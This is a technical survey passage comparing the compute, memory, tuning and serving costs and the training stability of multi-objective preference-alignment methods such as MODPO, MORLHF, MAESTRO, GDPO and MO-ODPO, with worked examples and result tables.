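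Scoring takes much less time than generation. In the *RollPacker* measurements, it took 5% to 13% of each step, and training the policy took 21% to 23%. These shares would change with larger reward models or more objectives. Zhou and colleagues built MORLHF's safety reward models on the 7-billion-parameter starting model, while Lee and colleagues used much smaller ones based on GPT-2. Part of MODPO's saving may therefore come from avoiding unusually large reward models.

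### Memory

PPO also has to keep more models in memory than MODPO. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the policy, the reference model, the critic and two reward models are all that size, they take up 70 gigabytes before training stores any gradients. MODPO needs a policy and a reference model, which together take up 28 gigabytes.

Developers can avoid much of this difference in memory. GRPO has no critic, and PPO's critic can share most of its parameters with the policy, although *RPEG* cautions that a shared model isn't always interchangeable with two separate ones. MAESTRO adds only a small output layer for each objective to the policy's own network. With low-rank adapters, switching the adapter off turns the policy back into the reference model, so developers don't need a second copy. He et al. also loaded the model at one byte per parameter,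 and could train MOC on a desktop computer with one GPU. Memory is a bigger obstacle for developers who want to update every parameter of a large model.

### Generating less often, or only once

Semi-online training can reduce idle time while still using fresh responses. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 for generation in their single-task runs. If the generating copy has to match the policy after every update, each group of GPUs often waits for the other. If the copy changes only every 100 updates, it can generate many batches in parallel while training continues. This did not reduce accuracy on mathematics. The model still generates the same number of responses, so the saving comes only from less idle time.

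If an offline dataset is to be on-policy at the start of training, the starting model has to generate the responses. But it does this only once, and the same dataset can then be used for every weight vector, whereas MORLHF generates new responses for each one.

### The cost of a whole front

For a front, the total cost is

N × c + R

where N is the number of models trained, c is the cost of training one, and R is the one-off cost of training the reward models.

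At the per-model rates for the safety task, training six models, one per preference weight, takes 24 GPU hours with MODPO and about 83 with MORLHF. MODPO's total roughly includes reward model training, because its harmlessness reward model was also one of the six. MORLHF's total excludes the training of the two reward models it needed. For question answering, training four models takes about 38 GPU hours with MODPO and about 136 with MORLHF. Both methods used public reward models for that task, but MORLHF also needed a new one for overall preference.

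At the same rates, training models for all 66 weight vectors for three objectives, in steps of 0.1, would take 264 GPU hours with MODPO and 911 with MORLHF. The 286 vectors for four objectives would take 1,144 and 3,947 GPU hours. Offline training takes fewer GPU hours per model but does not reduce N, the number of models.

A prompt-conditioned policy reduces N to one. Lee and colleagues compared total training costs on BeaverTails, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives:

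| Method | Models trained | GPU hours | GPU hours per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 11 | 101.94 | 9.27 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.37 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 20.12 | 20.12 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | At least 18.78 | At least 9.39 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 18.53 | 9.27 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 | 8.95 |

MAESTRO takes about as much compute to train as a single MORLHF model, so nearly all of its saving comes from training one model instead of eleven. Its adversary adds only eight responses to each batch of 64.

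Rewards-in-Context took more than twice as many hours to train as MAESTRO. Supervised steps are quick, but its offline stage alone had 20,000 of them, and rounds of generation and more training followed. The PPO methods also started from a model that had been through 20,000 supervised steps. Their totals appear to leave this out, because MORLHF and Rewarded Soups both come to 9.27 hours per model, with no extra time for a shared first stage. Part of MAESTRO's lead over Rewards-in-Context may therefore come from counting the supervised steps for one and not the other.

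Gupta and colleagues also found that training one shared model was faster than training separate ones. Their five separate online DPO models took about 26 hours in total, with one epoch each, while MO-ODPO reached a similar Pareto front in 10.4 hours, with two epochs.

### When one online policy becomes cheaper

Suppose training an offline model takes 0.29 times the compute of a PPO run, as in the MODPO safety tests, and training a prompt-conditioned PPO policy takes one full run, as was roughly true for MAESTRO. Three offline models then take 0.87 of a run and four take 1.16, so the online policy uses less compute if four or more weight settings each need their own offline model.

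This is only an illustration, because it joins the set-ups of two papers. They used different starting models, reward models and amounts of data, and a PPO run on BeaverTails cost 13.8 GPU hours in one and 9.3 in the other. The break-even point also moves easily:

- If the shared policy needs twice as much training as a model with fixed weights, the online policy is cheaper only from the seventh setting.
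- If long responses reduce the offline cost to 0.1 of a PPO run, the two approaches cost the same at ten settings.

The comparison also includes a shared model only on the online side. Offline models can be prompt-conditioned too, as in Controllable Preference Optimization, or merged, as in DPO soups. The next table extends the example to all of these options, with eleven weight settings and two objectives. One PPO run counts as 1.

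| | One model per weight setting | One model per objective, then merged | One prompt-conditioned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 3.2 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| PPO | 11 | 2 | 1 |

In these like-for-like comparisons, offline training is always cheaper, but the 0.29 figure for a conditioned offline model is optimistic. Controllable Preference Optimization used 120,000 preference pairs after a supervised stage, while MODPO used 10,000 examples for safety. Nobody has yet compared the cost of conditioned offline and online policies that reach equally good Pareto fronts, which is the comparison developers would need most.

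### Labels and reward models

GPU hours don't include the cost of human judgements. MODPO and the online methods can use a separate dataset for each objective, but Controllable Preference Optimization needs ratings on every objective for the same responses. Gupta and colleagues argue that collecting these ratings is laborious and probably expensive, even when an AI system supplies them. The method with the fewest GPU hours in the last table may therefore need the most expensive data. Adding one objective to 120,000 existing pairs could require up to 240,000 new ratings.

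Online training would need far more labels if people judged every response. One MAESTRO run on BeaverTails covers about 30,000 prompts, so two objectives would take around 60,000 judgements, and the eleven MORLHF models would take around 660,000. Frozen reward models remove the need for these judgements, and developers can often download them for free. When no suitable reward models exist, developers have to train one more for MORLHF than for MODPO.

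### Tuning and evaluation

Published training times usually cover only the final run, not the earlier search for good settings. Gupta and colleagues searched over two learning rates, two values of β and five Dirichlet parameters. Trying every combination once would take 20 runs, or about 208 hours per dataset for MO-ODPO, compared with 10.4 hours for the run they kept.

PPO has more settings to tune than DPO. Besides the settings both methods share, Zhou and colleagues list one for MODPO, β, and six for MORLHF, including the clipping range and the critic loss weight. Most developers leave some of these at their usual values, but each online trial run also takes about 3.5 times as much compute as an offline one.

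A prompt-conditioned policy has an advantage in tuning because every trial run shows the whole front. With separate models, settings that work at equal weights may fail at more extreme weights, so a careful developer has to test several weight vectors. Merged models also need tuning. Lee and colleagues found that the front of Bone Soups collapsed at some values of its mixing parameter, including the one its developers recommended, so its 18.78 GPU hours are a minimum.

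Evaluation takes additional time with any method. For Gupta and colleagues, each evaluation run took about an hour, longer than an epoch of supervised training.

### Serving the models and adding objectives

Separate models also take more memory to serve. Six complete 7-billion-parameter models take up 84 gigabytes. With the adapter settings in the MODPO experiments, each weight vector adds only about 67 million parameters, or 1% of the model, so six adapters fit in less than a gigabyte. The server still has to send each request to the right adapter, and it can offer only the weight vectors that have a trained adapter.

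Merging the models can provide any weighting of the objectives, but Gupta and colleagues warn that merging them separately for every request takes a lot of computation. Multi-Objective Decoding combines the next-word predictions of single-objective models as they write. It runs every model for every token, so two objectives double the computation. A prompt-conditioned policy avoids this extra computation and adds only a short instruction to each prompt.

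If a developer later adds a third objective and varies the weights in steps of 0.1, MODPO and MORLHF each need 55 more models, because the existing eleven cover only the cases where the new objective has no weight. At the safety rates, training them would take 220 GPU hours with MODPO and 759 with MORLHF. Rewarded Soups needs just one more model. A prompt-conditioned policy normally needs a new training run, which would take about 9 GPU hours if it took no longer than MAESTRO's run with two objectives. A developer may sometimes be able to postpone that run, since MAESTRO's training partly carried over to an objective it hadn't covered.

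## How stable each approach is

A failed run wastes GPU hours, so stability also affects cost. Zhou and colleagues call reinforcement learning unstable and present MODPO as the steadier alternative. *MGDA-Decoupled* likewise gives PPO's instability as a reason to stay with DPO. But "stable" can mean three things:

- **Smooth training:** the loss or reward improves steadily, without collapsing.
- **Repeatability:** a run with another random seed or slightly different settings gives a similar Pareto front.
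- **Steerability:** the model's answers change in line with the weight vector.

A method can do well on one measure of stability and badly on another. For example, a policy could have a smooth loss curve and give identical results across repeated runs, yet write the same answer at every preference weight.

### What repeated runs show

Zhou and colleagues argue that MODPO should train as smoothly as DPO because both solve the same classification problem. As evidence, they show that the two losses have similar training accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model predicts the annotator's choice. PPO has no equivalent measure, so this can't show that MODPO is more stable than MORLHF. The margin alone can also make a prediction correct. In the earlier example with a harmlessness gap of −2, the logit was 2 before the policy had learned anything.

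The MODPO fronts are not evidence of repeatability either, because the runs behind each front used different weights, not different seeds. Zhou and colleagues also tested each model every tenth of an epoch and left out results that were not on any front. For both MODPO and MORLHF, a run that peaked and then got worse would therefore look as good as one that stayed at its peak.

There is better evidence on repeatability for reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiments with five seeds. The table gives the standard deviation of each hypervolume as a percentage of its mean:

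| Method | BeaverTails: harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails: humour and helpfulness | Reddit TL;DR: quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Bone Soups | 1.1% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| MAESTRO | 2.1% | 3.1% | 7.5% |
| Panacea | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 3.3% | 10.8% | 2.6% |

Rewards-in-Context learns by imitation, and it was no more repeatable than the methods that use reinforcement learning. MAESTRO also stayed ahead of Bone Soups at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten, although both Pareto fronts shifted. So PPO can be fairly repeatable once someone has found workable settings. The experiment didn't include MODPO or any other offline DPO method, so it can't show whether offline or online training is more stable.

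### When rewards interfere

When reinforcement learning combines several rewards, the one whose scores vary most can dominate training. Suppose helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2, harmlessness scores have one of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. With equal weights, helpfulness accounts for 94% of the variance in the weighted sum, so the policy learns almost entirely from helpfulness. Giving both rewards the same influence would require weights of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness. MODPO can have the same problem because its margin uses the reward models' raw scores.

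Rewards of different types may also interfere with each other. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this explains MORLHF's weak question-answering results on relevance and factual accuracy, because combining discrete rewards with a continuous one may have added noise to the gradient. A single error changes a +1 or −1 reward by 2 but may barely change the continuous preference score.

This is a conjecture that no experiment tested in isolation. The discrete rewards also came throughout the answer, whereas the completeness reward came once, at the end, so timing could explain part of the difference. MORLHF still trailed MODPO on completeness, where both rewards were continuous, so discrete rewards can't explain the whole difference.

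### How GRPO can hide differences between objectives

GRPO usually adds up each response's rewards and then normalises the totals within a group of responses. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA show what this loses, using an example with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1.

If the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.5 / 0.71 and 0.5 / 0.71, or about −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are −1 / 1.41 and 1 / 1.41. These are also about −0.71 and 0.71, even though the better response now meets both goals instead of one.

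Their remedy is group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), which normalises each reward separately before adding them:

| Rewards of the two responses | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

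In the last row, the objectives truly conflict, and GDPO with equal weights treats the two responses as equal, just as GRPO does. Liu and colleagues also say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages for three responses that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. The advantages for each reward are non-zero, but they cancel when added with equal weights. GDPO therefore recovers information about how many goals a response meets, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between them.

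A simpler fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The advantages in the first two rows then become ±0.5 and ±1. But with more responses per prompt, this fix distinguishes far fewer combinations of rewards than GDPO.

### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO multiplies each normalised advantage by its weight, sums the results, and normalises that sum across the whole batch. This second normalisation stops the updates from growing as developers add objectives. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, notes that the rest of the GRPO update stays the same.

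Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on three tasks:

- **Tool use:** They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B five times on about 4,000 examples, with one reward for correct tool calls and another for the right format. GDPO reached higher values of both rewards than GRPO. GRPO without the standard deviation matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to converge on format.
- **Mathematics:** The rewards were for correct answers and for keeping to a length limit. With GRPO, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while with GDPO it kept rising. On AIME, a set of competition problems, GDPO's accuracy was up to 6.3% higher for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and 2.3% higher for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.
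- **Programming:** GDPO also did better with three rewards, which covered passing tests, response length and bugs.

The decline after 400 steps supports the claim that online training can be unstable, but a change to the advantage calculation can prevent that decline.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed adjusting rewards automatically according to their variance. Its analysis shows that this makes every reward contribute evenly to the loss, so developers don't have to tune the scales by hand. With ordinary GRPO, a policy could improve one objective at the expense of the rest. MO-GRPO learned more stably and outperformed GRPO on bandit problems (simple repeated choices with uncertain rewards), translation from English into Japanese and Chinese, and instruction following. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, uses GDPO for the same reason, because the reward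 with the highest variance can otherwise dominate, whatever its weight.

Separate normalisation can amplify noise in multi-objective alignment. Suppose two answers about the boiling point of water score 0.98 and 0.99 for harmlessness. Normalisation turns that gap, which is probably noise, into advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, as large as those for a dangerous answer and a safe one. A weight of 0.5 then no longer corresponds to a fixed amount of reward, and the policy no longer optimises quite the same weighted sum as MODPO or MORLHF. This risk is probably greater with learned reward models than with programs that check an answer's format or length.

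Putting rewards on the same scale doesn't guarantee that the weights will control the trade-off either. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, the policy often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights. Counting the easy reward only when the harder one reached a threshold worked better than raising the harder one's weight. For example, a response would earn credit for being short only if its answer was correct. This suits a developer with a clear priority, but it would limit users who want to choose the trade-off themselves.

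### What a falling DPO loss can hide

DPO avoids these problems with advantages, and its loss usually falls smoothly. But a lower loss doesn't always mean a better model.

One reason is overfitting, because training can keep lowering the loss on a pair that has only one label. With β at 0.1, the log-probability gap must change by about 30 to lower the loss on a pair to 0.05, and by about 53 to lower it to 0.005. The policy already ranks the pair correctly at 0.05, so the extra change mostly adds drift. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work showing that offline methods overfit quickly. In the random-label experiment described earlier, a DPO policy overfitted so much that it memorised meaningless preferences.

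A model trained on several objectives can overfit to some sooner than others. In the *MGDA-Decoupled* experiments, the largest dataset determined the number of training steps, and the training code repeated examples from the smaller datasets to fill those steps. The model could therefore start memorising one objective's labels while it was still learning from another's.

The probability of the preferred response can also fall. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can improve while both become less likely:

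| | Log-probability of y⁺ | Log-probability of y⁻ | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −100 | 0.69 |
| After training | −110 | −140 | 0.05 |

The loss has fallen by more than 90%, but the preferred response is now about 22,000 times less likely. This can happen when the two responses share many words, because an update against y⁻ also lowers the probability of those shared words. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones nobody judged. In the simulation by Song and colleagues, DPO lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data in this way.

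Online DPO uses the same loss, so its preferred responses can also become less likely. But the responses that gain probability appear in later batches, where the judge can rate them lower. Developers who train offline can at least track the log-probability of y⁺ alongside the loss.

A larger β limits drift, and offline training sometimes needs it. *MGDA-Decoupled* used β = 0.5 because training was unstable at lower values, whereas Gupta and colleagues trained MO-ODPO at 0.01. The models and learning rates also differed, so this isn't a direct comparison. A reward gap of 2 requires a log-probability change of only 4 at β = 0.5, compared with 20 at β = 0.1. A large β can therefore make training smoother but the front narrower.

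### MODPO when the labelled objective has little weight

MODPO has its own additional problem because its loss divides by w, the weight on the objective with human labels. For example, if the labels are for helpfulness and the two responses in a pair differ by 2 points in harmlessness, the size of the update is proportional to σ(−z) / w, where z is the logit. Before training, z is −2(1 − w) / w if the annotator chose the more harmless response and 2(1 − w) / w otherwise.

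| Weight on helpfulness | Loss if the label favours the more harmless response | Size of that update | Loss if the label favours the less harmless response | Size of that update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.13 | 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 5 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

As w approaches zero, each pair causes either a very large update or almost none. At first, the policy learns only from pairs in which the more helpful response is also the more harmless one, which excludes more than half of the pairs in BeaverTails. It starts learning from the excluded pairs only once it favours the more harmless response by about as much as the margin requires.

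The best Δ_policy approaches the harmlessness gap as w falls, so the target remains sensible, but it can be hard to reach. Near the target, the gradient changes up to 25 times as sharply at w = 0.1 as at w = 0.5, so a learning rate that works at equal weights can overshoot. Optimisers such as Adam, which scale each step by the recent size of the gradients, cancel much of the overall factor of 1/w, but they don't restore the updates from the pairs that contribute nothing.

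Zhou and colleagues used this loss with weights as low as 0.2 in the safety tests and 0.1 in question answering. MODPO worked at those weights, so any serious trouble probably begins below 0.1.

A developer with human labels on both objectives can keep the divisor w at 0.5 or above by always using the labels of the more heavily weighted objective. In an ablation, the choice of dataset for the margin made little difference to the front. The version with random labels also avoids a small divisor, because it puts every real objective in the margin and divides by 1, but it gives up the information in the human labels, and the random labels add noise.

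### Pairs on which the objectives disagree

Conflicting pairs also make the loss harder to interpret. Suppose DPO loss weighting gives helpfulness a weight of w, and the two objectives favour different responses. The loss on that pair is

−w log σ(z) − (1 − w) log σ(−z)

where z is the DPO logit for the more helpful response. It is lowest when σ(z) = w. With equal weights, that means z = 0, so the pair teaches the policy to leave the balance between the two responses where it was. The loss can't go below 0.69 there, or below 0.50 when w is 0.8. A loss curve that levels off early may therefore reflect conflict rather than failure, and developers can't compare its height across weights.

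Chen and colleagues attribute instability to simple weighted losses. One source of it is conflict between the gradients of different objectives, which they correct. They warn that the correction can also be unstable, because gradients are noisy in a model with billions of parameters.

Conflicts are at least as common in responses that models have just written. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way, before any training on those rewards:

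| Dataset and objectives | Pairs ranked the same way | Rank correlation of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| BeaverTails: harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| BeaverTails: humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| HH-RLHF: humour and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Reddit TL;DR: quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 |

On BeaverTails, harmlessness and helpfulness preferences conflicted on about 74% of freshly sampled pairs, compared with 54% of pairs in the original dataset. The original pairs came from a different model and had different judges, so fresh sampling may not have caused the increase, but it didn't remove the conflicts.

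MO-ODPO gives each pair a single label, so the objectives don't push the policy in opposite directions on the same pair. The method also depends on conflicting pairs, because only their labels can change with the weights. If one response is better on both objectives, it wins at every weight, and the policy can't learn from that pair how to respond to the weights. Evidence that conflicting pairs harm loss weighting and DPO soups therefore doesn't mean that a prompt-conditioned policy should avoid them.

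### Choosing which weights to train on

Prompt-conditioned policies are also sensitive to how often each weight vector comes up in training. For two objectives, the Dirichlet parameter α changes this a great deal:

| α for both objectives | Weights within 0.1 of either end | Weights between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

Gupta and colleagues found that a poorly chosen α made MO-ODPO collapse in opposite ways on their two datasets. On HH-RLHF, a low α produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On TL;DR, a high α produced similar summaries at every weight, clustered around one point on the Pareto front.

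Lee and colleagues compared fixed settings with MAESTRO's adversary. Under PPO, the fixed settings showed a similar reversal, and none worked well for both pairs of objectives. For humour and helpfulness, the Pareto front collapsed with an α of 5 and was restored with an α of 0.5.

How strongly the objectives conflict may explain the reversal. When they conflict strongly, as harmlessness and helpfulness do, the policy easily learns the two extremes and needs training on intermediate weights. When the conflict is weaker, one compromise scores fairly well at every weighting, and the policy needs training on extreme weights to learn to vary its answers. The agreement rates fit this explanation, but they cover only a few pairs of objectives.

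The collapse happened with both DPO and PPO, so it comes from conditioning one model on the weights rather than from either loss. MODPO and MORLHF avoid it because each run uses a fixed weight vector. An offline conditioned model could have the same problem if its training prompts rarely included some trade-offs. GRPO's trouble with summed rewards comes from online reinforcement learning, since it can occur even when the weight vector is fixed.

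Tuning α isn't always enough. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce MO-ODPO, even though they tested three values of α, three learning rates and two values of β, and trained for up to four epochs. They suggest that the starting model's responses must already differ on the objectives, because otherwise changing the objective weights rarely changes the label. They also trained adapters, whereas the original experiments updated all the model's parameters.

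The KL penalty can also be too strict for a shared policy. If the weights average 0.5, a policy that ignores them receives each reward at half strength but incurs the full penalty. Lee and colleagues show that halving β would compensate for this with two objectives. Halving β improved MAESTRO's front on HH-RLHF, but they also raised the policy's target for KL divergence, which could account for some of the gain.

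A good average score can hide weak steerability. In one TL;DR example from Gupta and colleagues, the prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning policy wrote almost the same summary with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 as with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The main difference was an unfinished sentence beginning "The post is about a". MO-ODPO's summaries differed more, but the MI-EPO paper later reported that MO-ODPO's rewards at different weights still overlapped heavily.

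Sometimes a narrow front comes from the rewards rather than from online training or conditioning. In the summarisation test where MAESTRO wrote almost the same summary at every weight, MORLHF's separately trained models had only a slightly wider front, because the two rewards left little trade-off to learn.
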